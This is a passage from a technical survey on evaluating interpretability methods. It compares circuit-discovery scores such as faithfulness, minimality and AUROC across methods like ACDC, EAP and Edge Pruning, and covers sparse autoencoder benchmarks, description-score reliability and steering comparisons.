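A minimal circuit can still include nodes the task doesn't need. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node, A, does the whole task, and two others always output −1 and +1 respectively, so they cancel out. Under zero ablation, the circuit with all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing just one of the constant nodes ruins the output. But A by itself also meets all three criteria.

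Whether a circuit counts as minimal also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as one node, removing that node changes nothing, so the three-part circuit is no longer minimal. Testing groups of components as well as single ones would show that the constants can be removed together, but it would require a much larger search. This exact example also depends on zero ablation, since mean ablation and resampling would leave both constants in place.

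Trained models show the same dependence. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed important when a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero (zero ablation) reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, which makes the neurons look necessary. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions (resampling) had almost no effect because the values barely differed between questions, so the neurons look unnecessary by that test.

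In a second experiment, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. The questions needed two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying in the neurons' values from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Half of those 28 needed only one or two neurons, and none needed more than eight. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so those groups have no single minimal core. The experiment identifies neurons that can redirect an answer, which aren't necessarily the ones that normally produce it.

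A circuit's size also depends on which parts of the model count as nodes, as well as on whether nodes or edges are counted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, circuits made of the values inside each MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLPs' outputs. When the researchers scored connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed around 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

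### Turning the criteria into tests

Wang and colleagues' criteria leave open how small a gap must be to count as small. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced that judgment with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
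- Independence: after ablating the circuit, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance across prompts.
- Minimality: removing any edge should usually change performance more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six known circuits, including one for induction, the completion of repeated text.

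| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Only the compiled programs passed every test. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all of them, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they aren't arbitrary.

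A pass on the first two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest passes, even though one that does very slightly worse on every prompt fails.

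The minimality results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found a use for all 26 heads. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful. The results differ partly because one study tested heads and the other tested edges. The tests also treat backups in opposite ways. Shi and colleagues remove each edge with the rest of the circuit in place, so in the ten-component reference {A, B, C, N}, both A and B would look unnecessary, and the incomplete circuit {A, C, N} would pass. This version of minimality can therefore lower a circuit's score for including the redundant parts that completeness requires.

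Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they replaced signals with those from corrupted prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They suspect an artifact of the prompts used for the replacements. Suppressors left outside the circuit could also contribute, as they do when ablating Method 3's circuit takes the output below zero.

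## Edge and node AUROC, and why it can contradict faithfulness

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality depend on how the model behaves after an ablation. AUROC only compares a method's ranking of edges with the reference, so computing it doesn't require running a circuit.

### Counting pairs

Take one edge from the reference and one from outside it. The method gets the pair right if it gives the reference edge the higher score. AUROC is the share of all such pairs that the method gets right, with ties counting as half:

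AUROC = (correct pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (reference edges × other edges)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rank reference edges lower than other edges.

The ten-component model has four reference components (A, B, C and N) and six idle ones, which makes 24 pairs.

- Method 1 ranks A, C and N above all six idle components but puts B last, so it gets 18 of 24 pairs right (0.75).
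- Method 2 ranks A, B and N above all six and C above five, so it gets 23 of 24 right (0.96).
- Method 3 ranks A, C and B above all six but puts N last, so it gets 18 of 24 right (0.75).

Method 2 gets a much higher AUROC, even though its three-component circuit produces only half of the model's output. AUROC depends on how far down the ranking a reference component falls, regardless of what that component does. Method 2 ranks C only one place too low, but C supplies half of the output. Method 1 ranks B last, which makes no difference to the output as long as A is in the circuit.

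### The curve behind the number

AUROC is named after the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cutoff changes. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of reference edges that the circuit includes. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reference edges that it includes.

For Method 2, the first three components raise the true-positive rate to 3/4 with no false positives. Adding Z1 raises the false-positive rate to 1/6, and then adding C raises the true-positive rate to 1. The area under the curve is 1/6 × 3/4 + 5/6 × 1 = 0.96, which equals the share of correct pairs.

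Conmy and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring along with ACDC. Because ACDC returns a circuit instead of a ranking, they ran it at many thresholds and plotted each circuit's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. They kept only the points that no other circuit beat on both rates, and joined them with what they call pessimistic segments. From each point, the curve stays flat until it reaches the next point's false-positive rate, then goes straight up to that point.

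The choice of segments can change the score noticeably. Suppose ACDC tests B before A in the ten-component model, so its best circuit is {A, C, N}, with a true-positive rate of 3/4 and no false positives. The next point on the curve is the full model, where both rates are 1. Pessimistic segments give an area of 0.75, while a straight line between the points gives 0.875. The straight line treats B as tied with the six idle components, while the pessimistic curve counts those ties as errors.

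### From edges to nodes

Published circuits often list only nodes, so researchers also compute a node AUROC. If a method returns edges, they first have to convert those edges into nodes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count a node as included if the circuit contains at least one edge attached to it. For a method that ranks edges, this is the same as giving each node the score of its highest-scoring edge.

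This rule is lenient because a circuit that keeps one edge for each reference node has perfect node recall, even if it leaves out most of the connections between those nodes. The rule also ranks a node with one strong edge above a node with a hundred moderately strong ones, although the second might matter more in total.

Going from nodes to edges causes the opposite problem. Two of the methods Conmy and colleagues tested select nodes, and the resulting circuit includes every edge between them. Even a perfect selection of nodes can therefore include many edges that aren't in the reference. Edge references for the same published circuit also differ. Conmy and colleagues' IOI reference has 1,041 edges, while the version Geng and colleagues used has 963.

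### High AUROC with a poor small circuit

In a real model, reference edges are rare. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, of which only 235 belong to the Greater-Than reference. Consider two imaginary rankings of these edges:

- The first puts 500 wrong edges at the top, followed by all 235 reference edges, then everything else.
- The second puts 118 of the reference edges at the top and scatters the other 117 at random.

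The first ranking has an AUROC of 0.98 because it places each reference edge above 31,756 of the 32,256 non-reference edges. The second has an AUROC of about 0.75. But if a researcher takes the top 235 edges as the circuit, the first ranking's circuit contains no reference edges and the second's contains about 118.

AUROC gives little weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters for a small circuit. The first 1% of the false-positive axis covers about 323 edges, more than the whole reference, but contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A circuit with 90% of the reference edges and only 5% of the others looks good on a ROC curve, but its precision is only 12%. Hanna and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting precision against recall when they compare circuits with published ones.

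### All the example's scores

The table collects every score for the three methods in the ten-component model.

| Score | Best value | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Precision, recall at size 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0.75 |
| Precision, recall at size 5 | 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.75 |
| Faithfulness at size 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
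| Mean faithfulness (CPR-style) | highest | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.175 |
| Mean distance from 1 (CMD-style) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| CRS | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Behavior left after ablating the top 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Largest incompleteness score at size 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimality at size 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Each method comes first on at least one score. Method 1 has the most faithful circuit at size three and the best CMD-style score. Method 2 has the best AUROC, and Method 3 has the best CPR-style score and comes closest to completeness at size three.

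### How the early studies ranked methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for finding circuits. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, and SP (Subnetwork Probing) learns a mask over components. The table gives edge AUROC first and node AUROC second, both with resampling.

| Task, and metric used in the search | ACDC | HISP | SP |
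|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869, 0.880 | 0.789, 0.668 | 0.823, 0.842 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853, 0.890 | 0.693, 0.642 | 0.806, 0.827 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982, 0.950 | 0.805, 0.881 | 0.937, 0.928 |
| IOI, logit difference | 0.589, 0.777 | 0.836, 0.728 | 0.707, 0.797 |
| Greater-Than, probability difference | 0.461, 0.766 | 0.706, 0.631 | 0.812, 0.811 |
| Docstring, task's own metric | 0.972, 0.938 | 0.821, 0.889 | 0.942, 0.941 |

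ACDC leads on all three tasks when the search uses KL divergence. With logit difference on IOI, HISP has the best edge AUROC but the worst node AUROC. Switching from resampling to zero ablation with KL divergence lowered ACDC's edge AUROC on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539, while HISP's only changed from 0.789 to 0.792. The ranking of methods by AUROC alone can therefore reverse depending on the search metric, the type of ablation, and whether edges or nodes are scored.

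Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that their references probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones, but others still adopted the approach. Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a discussion of the ACDC paper, describes the paper's results as relatively poor. In it, David Bau argues that the paper's main value was the idea of automating circuit discovery and testing the algorithms against known circuits.

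Syed and colleagues then used the same kind of test to argue that EAP was better than ACDC. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. This was surprising because EAP only estimates the ablation effects that ACDC measures. On Docstring, the estimates were typically about twice the real effects. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all of them would not change the AUROC.

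On IOI, only six edges outside the reference had an EAP score beyond ±0.25, so nearly all the strongest edges belonged to the reference. But scores for edges from several classes of heads, including the S-inhibition heads, were centered on zero. Edges with scores near zero are hard to tell from idle ones, even if the heads they come from are essential to the published explanation.

Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had selected worked better on Docstring than EAP alone. They acknowledged that overlap with a human-made circuit is a limited test, since it can't be used on tasks that nobody has explained.

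### Similar overlap, different faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit that resembles the published one also behaves like the model. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

Their study had no published circuit for subject-verb agreement, so they compared EAP and EAP-IG with circuits based on exact measurements of each edge's effect. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the exact circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP's circuits for this task remained completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

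The missing edge was part of a wider problem with EAP's selections. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only replacement signals and couldn't pass on any information about the prompt. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads before testing, which removed EAP's circuits entirely at 100 and 200 edges.

They also studied overlap between tasks. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other tasks. If two tasks use the same mechanism, each task's circuit should work on the other task. They measured overlap in the same way as for the Pythia circuits, but for nodes as well as edges.

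Overlap turned out to be a good predictor on average. Its correlation with faithfulness across tasks was 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of that comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks, while nearly identical circuits usually do. In the middle, overlap says much less:

- The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task.
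- The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than, one with prices and one with number sequences, had a similar node overlap of 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

A symmetric measure of overlap cannot account for the first case, because it gives a single number for a pair of circuits that behave differently in each direction. Hanna and colleagues tried recall instead, which allows for circuits of different sizes. Recall reflected the broad reach of the large category circuit but overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

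These results are strong evidence against using overlap in place of faithfulness, but they don't show that overlap is useless. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a complete published circuit could measure completeness, if researchers could trust that circuit.

### A more faithful method with the same AUROC

Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges by minimizing the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. They tested it on GPT-2 small using an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates. All the circuits contained about 3.4% of the model's edges.

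| Method | KL divergence, 200 discovery prompts | KL divergence, 400 discovery prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 |

Lower is better, so Edge Pruning is well ahead and EAP is far behind ACDC. Syed and colleagues' overall conclusion from AUROC was the reverse, with EAP ahead of ACDC. The prompts and circuit sizes differ between the two studies, which may explain part of the reversal.

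Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning's node AUROC was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than, even though Edge Pruning was considerably more faithful on both tasks.

Some of this gap comes from how Bhaskar and colleagues measured the two scores. Edge Pruning trains on KL divergence, so it should do well on that measure, although they tested it on separate prompts. Their AUROC counts a node if any of its edges is in the circuit, so it doesn't change when a method finds better edges between the same nodes. For IOI, it also leaves out MLPs because the published circuit covers only attention heads.

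### Exact measurements and a score below chance

Mueller and colleagues report AUROC and CMD for the same methods, but on different models. They compute AUROC on a small transformer with six layers and four heads per layer, which they trained in the style of InterpBench to contain a known IOI circuit. For CMD, they use ordinary language models, whose reference circuits they don't know for certain.

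The table gives their results for IOI. For CMD, the random row averages three sets of random scores. NAP is the version of attribution patching that scores neurons instead of edges. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the prompts' inputs, and the other interpolates between the signals at each layer.

| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
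|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, least damaging constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EActP | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

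EActP, which measures the exact effect of ablating each edge, has the best CMD and the highest CPR (2.30) on GPT-2 small, but the worst AUROC. IFR ties with the inputs version of EAP-IG on AUROC, but its CMD on GPT-2 small is 14 times as large.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Over the eleven rows for GPT-2 small, the correlation between AUROC and CMD is only about 0.12, with the lowest CMD ranked first. A common shortcut formula that ignores ties gives 0.14.

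That low figure depends heavily on EActP. Without EActP, the correlation rises to about 0.5, which could still easily arise by chance with only ten rows. When CMD is measured on Qwen, where EActP does badly, the correlation over all eleven rows is 0.69, and on a multiple-choice task in the same model it is 0.62. AUROC on the small model therefore predicts CMD moderately well in some cases and hardly at all in others.

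The two scores come from different models, so a low correlation doesn't prove that they disagree about the same circuit. A method may work better on GPT-2 small than on the purpose-trained model. Hanna and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured overlap and faithfulness on the same circuits.

The AUROC of 0.28 is still hard to explain. Mueller and colleagues suggest that EActP may have suffered because its long running time forced them to use fewer prompts, and because it tests edges one at a time. Too few prompts would add noise, which usually pulls AUROC toward 0.5 rather than below it. Testing edges one at a time didn't prevent EActP from doing best on GPT-2 small. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, about as good as EAP-IG's, so the scores seem to contain information about the circuit but rank the edges in the wrong order.

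The random row roughly shows how much chance affects these scores. Random rankings should average 0.5, but the reported figure is 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may mean very little.

The ranking of methods by AUROC can also differ between purpose-trained models, even though each model has its reference built in. When Gupta and colleagues tested methods on InterpBench itself, ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well and EAP did poorly. In Mueller and colleagues' model, EAP with resampling scored slightly higher than the inputs version of EAP-IG.

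### Why the scores disagree

AUROC scores each reference edge separately and with equal weight, but edges in a circuit depend on one another. If a signal has to pass through a chain of ten edges, a circuit with nine of them has a precision of 100%, a recall of 90% and a faithfulness of 0. Something similar happened to EAP on subject-verb agreement, where the missing edge into the first MLP mattered far more than its share of the overlap.

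Many evaluations build the circuit step by step to avoid broken chains. Hanna and colleagues start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues do the same for IFR, which otherwise performs badly. The circuit scored for faithfulness can therefore contain different edges from those at the top of the ranking that AUROC evaluates.

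Redundancy can also cause the opposite disagreement, where a faithful circuit gets a low AUROC. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits for a task were about equally faithful, but the overlap between any two (intersection over union) was usually between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that circuits of equal size shared about 67% to 82% of their edges. If a researcher chose any one of these circuits as the reference, the others would lose points for edges that made little difference to faithfulness.

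The reference can leave out a backup too. Suppose analysts had published {A, C, N} as the reference for the ten-component model. This set reproduces the model's output perfectly, but B would then count as a wrong answer, and the AUROCs would change as follows.

| Reference | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, N | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| A, C, N | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Method 1 now gets a perfect score for making the same omission as the analysts.

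Methods that test edges one at a time have particular trouble with redundancy. In the ten-component model, only C and N change the output when removed alone, so A and B tie with the idle components. Ranking these effects by absolute size gives an AUROC of 0.75. Ranking them from most helpful to most harmful puts N last and lowers the AUROC to 0.5, the same as guessing.

The second ordering, which Mueller and colleagues use for CPR, is wrong for a reference that includes suppressors. If suppressors made up a larger share of the reference, ordering by sign could push AUROC below 0.5. This is one possible explanation for EActP's score of 0.28.

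The sign of a component's effect also influences whether ACDC finds it. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed all of the IOI circuit's suppressor heads when it searched with logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Leaving these heads out lowers AUROC but tends to raise CPR.

Finally, the reference and the recovered circuit may come from different prompts. The published IOI circuit is fixed, but researchers have searched for IOI circuits using between one and 30 sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found almost separate circuits for different templates in subject-verb agreement. If something similar happens in IOI, a method could correctly find edges that matter for the new prompts, and AUROC would count them as errors. Conmy and colleagues found that the methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, which supplied the replacement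 signals.

Faithfulness is not always the right score when the two disagree. Conmy and colleagues ran the three search methods on networks altered so that they should no longer have been able to do the task. HISP and SP still seemed to find circuits that did it, at least with zero ablation. Any such circuit must be spurious, so a search can produce the desired behavior without finding a mechanism that the original network uses. AUROC can expose this failure when researchers know the true circuit because they built it into the model.

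As a compromise, Hanna and colleagues propose weighting each edge by its importance when measuring overlap, which would require published circuits to include a score for every edge. The missing edge into the first MLP would then count for more. But if the weights came from ablating one edge at a time, backups would still be a problem, because A and B would both have a weight of zero.

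## The same disagreement for learned features

A circuit consists of parts the model already has, such as heads and MLPs. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers first break the model's activations into learned features that should be easier to interpret. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so SAEs have the same reference problem as circuits, and their scores disagree in similar ways.

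### What SAE training rewards

An SAE takes a vector x from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, and computes

h = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature, and there are far more features than dimensions in x. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. In the basic version, training minimizes

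‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active features per token. A common score for reconstruction is the loss recovered,

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when x̂ replaces x, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace x. This is the same kind of ratio as faithfulness, and it depends on the baseline in the same way. Suppose the normal loss is 3, zero ablation raises it to 12, and the reconstruction gives 3.3. The loss recovered is 0.97, although the model's loss has risen by 10%.

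Neither score measures whether the features make sense. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could have a separate feature for every activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 but reveal nothing about the model.

The scores can even favor worse features. Suppose half of all texts about mammals are about pigs. An SAE with a "mammal" feature and a "pig" feature needs two active features for texts about pigs and one for texts about other mammals, or 1.5 on average. If the "pig" direction also includes the "mammal" direction, the "mammal" feature can stay off for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good and the average falls to 1, but the "mammal" feature now misses half of the texts about mammals, a problem researchers call feature absorption.

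### Do gains in reconstruction carry over?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. Besides loss recovered, the benchmark has seven metrics:

- Description score: can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict when it activates?
- Sparse probing: can a classifier detect a concept from only one or a few features?
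- Absorption: how often do the main features for a word's first letter fail to activate fully, while other features compensate?
- RAVEL: can changing some features alter one fact but not related ones, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French?
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): does ablating a few features remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to detect professions?
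- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): does ablating the features for one concept harm only the classifier for that concept?
- Unlearning: does suppressing features remove dangerous knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge?

With L0 below 100, a design called BatchTopK had the best reconstruction for its sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested dictionary, ranked fifth of seven. But in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

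The ranking of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-anneal SAEs but had more absorption. The basic ReLU design recovered the least loss, but its largest SAEs were the best at detecting a concept from a single feature when L0 was above 200.

Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and description scores, but for most designs they worsened absorption and SCR. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and descriptions would miss that the features had become worse at isolating concepts.

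These results depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly. Several metrics also cover only a few concepts and are noisy. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can supply the missing reference by generating artificial activations from features they choose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, as features in real models seem to. Like Tracr's compiled programs, these artificial activations provide only a minimum test.

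In experiments on synthetic data, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select features with a more flexible procedure, reconstructed the data better without learning its true features. They did so by exploiting the noise that overlapping features create. The disagreement between reconstruction and feature recovery can't come from a faulty reference, because the researchers built the true features into the data.

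Synthetic data can also test the metrics themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 35 SAEs trained on such data, plus three deliberately damaged ones and a "perfect oracle" built from 4,096 of the true features. A sound metric should rank the oracle first and the damaged SAEs last.

### How stable are description scores?

Description scores are popular because they need no labeled concepts. In SAEBench, a language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a description. A judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new text sequences activate the feature, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Ten of the sequences are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71% if none of those ten activated the feature. Each answer changes a feature's score by about seven percentage points.

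van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much such scores depend on the procedure. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four kinds of score:

- Simulation: the correlation between predicted and actual activations on each token.
- Detection: the AUROC for telling sequences that activate the feature from sequences that don't.
- Fuzzing: the AUROC for judging whether marked tokens fit the description.
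- Purity: whether the feature's highest activations occur only on the concept described.

For each score, they varied the text corpus, the random draw of example texts, the model that wrote the descriptions (the explainer), and the wording. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

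| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Some features may behave differently in different kinds of text, which would explain part of the corpus effect but not the effect of the random draw. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring from another about as much as chance would predict. Anyone who picks a feature to study because of its high score may be picking it largely by luck.

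The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure rather than in SAEs. The random draw is a bigger problem for single features than for averages. If the errors are independent, averaging over the 1,000 features that SAEBench samples would shrink them about 32-fold. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the corpus, however, and Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus. The study covered one layer per model and used a single judge.

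### Testing the metrics against a theory

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) propose a theoretical way to choose between metrics. A feature is polysemantic if it mixes several concepts. They measure this, when the true concept directions are known, by scoring each feature as 1 − c², where c is its cosine similarity to the closest concept, and averaging over features. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

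If two concepts often occur together, mixing them in a single feature can make the representation sparser, because one feature is active instead of two. Mencattini and colleagues prove that loosening the limits on L0 and reconstruction error never raises the lowest achievable polysemanticity.

In real models, they test whether a metric follows this pattern, since the true concepts are unknown. They take pairs of SAEs in which one is at least as good on both sparsity and reconstruction, and better on at least one. They argue that the better SAE should also be at least as polysemantic as the other. The violation rate is the share of pairs in which a metric implies the opposite, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance. They also report a rank correlation, for which 1 is ideal. The table gives results for TopK SAEs on Gemma, using the published SAEBench scores.

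| Metric | Violation rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description score | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Absorption, TPP and a measure of isolation were close to chance. No metric clearly passed, and the expensive description score did worst.

The test is weaker than the theorem because it compares particular trained SAEs, whereas the theorem concerns the best possible SAE within a class. A badly trained SAE could have a high L0, a large error and very mixed features, and a metric that correctly detected the mixing would be counted as violating the condition. Dictionary size may also matter. Larger SAEs tend to have better reconstruction and description scores, and they have more room to give each concept its own feature. If the pairs include SAEs of different sizes, part of the 0.89 could reflect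 a real improvement. Mencattini and colleagues present their condition as necessary rather than sufficient, and their results as evidence of misalignment, not a definitive measurement of interpretability.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A feature can also be scored by how well it works in a task. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on detection and steering, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and 500 concepts per layer. For detection, a method had to tell passages that contain a concept from passages that don't, and was scored by AUROC. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

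A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
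| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector but steers worse than the SAE feature chosen by its description. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both tasks and is the only method besides prompting that does well on both. The rank correlation between detection and steering across the nine methods is 0.33, but it rises to 0.67 without the linear probe, so it depends heavily on that one method.

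Choosing the SAE feature with labeled data raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. A classifier that only counted words in the passage, without looking inside the model, reached 0.914 on detection.

A small example shows why a good detector can steer badly. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the concept's strength plus some unrelated signal, and the second is the unrelated signal alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1), but the model represents the concept along (1, 0). Adding the detector's direction to the activation strengthens the concept but also changes the unrelated signal. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept would give (1, 0), which may partly explain why difference in means steers better than the probe.

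SAE features may have done badly partly because their descriptions were poor, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labeling features from data instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, matched each feature to the user-assigned tag it predicted best, and kept the 50 best pairs. They also chose the steering strength separately for each pair.

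On several forums, the SAE features then steered about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which averaged 0.615. They still scored below prompting overall, though the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. This is good evidence that AxBench underrated SAEs, but the comparison with LoRA favors them. The LoRA result came from AxBench's original concepts, and prompting improved with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Because only the best-matched pairs were kept, the results also apply only to concepts that SAEs represent well, which may not include the one a user needs.

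Jørgensen and Hansen report that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found some correlation between description scores and steering performance, strongest in very sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen's own results suggest that high sparsity isn't crucial for steering.

### Matching features to variables in an algorithm

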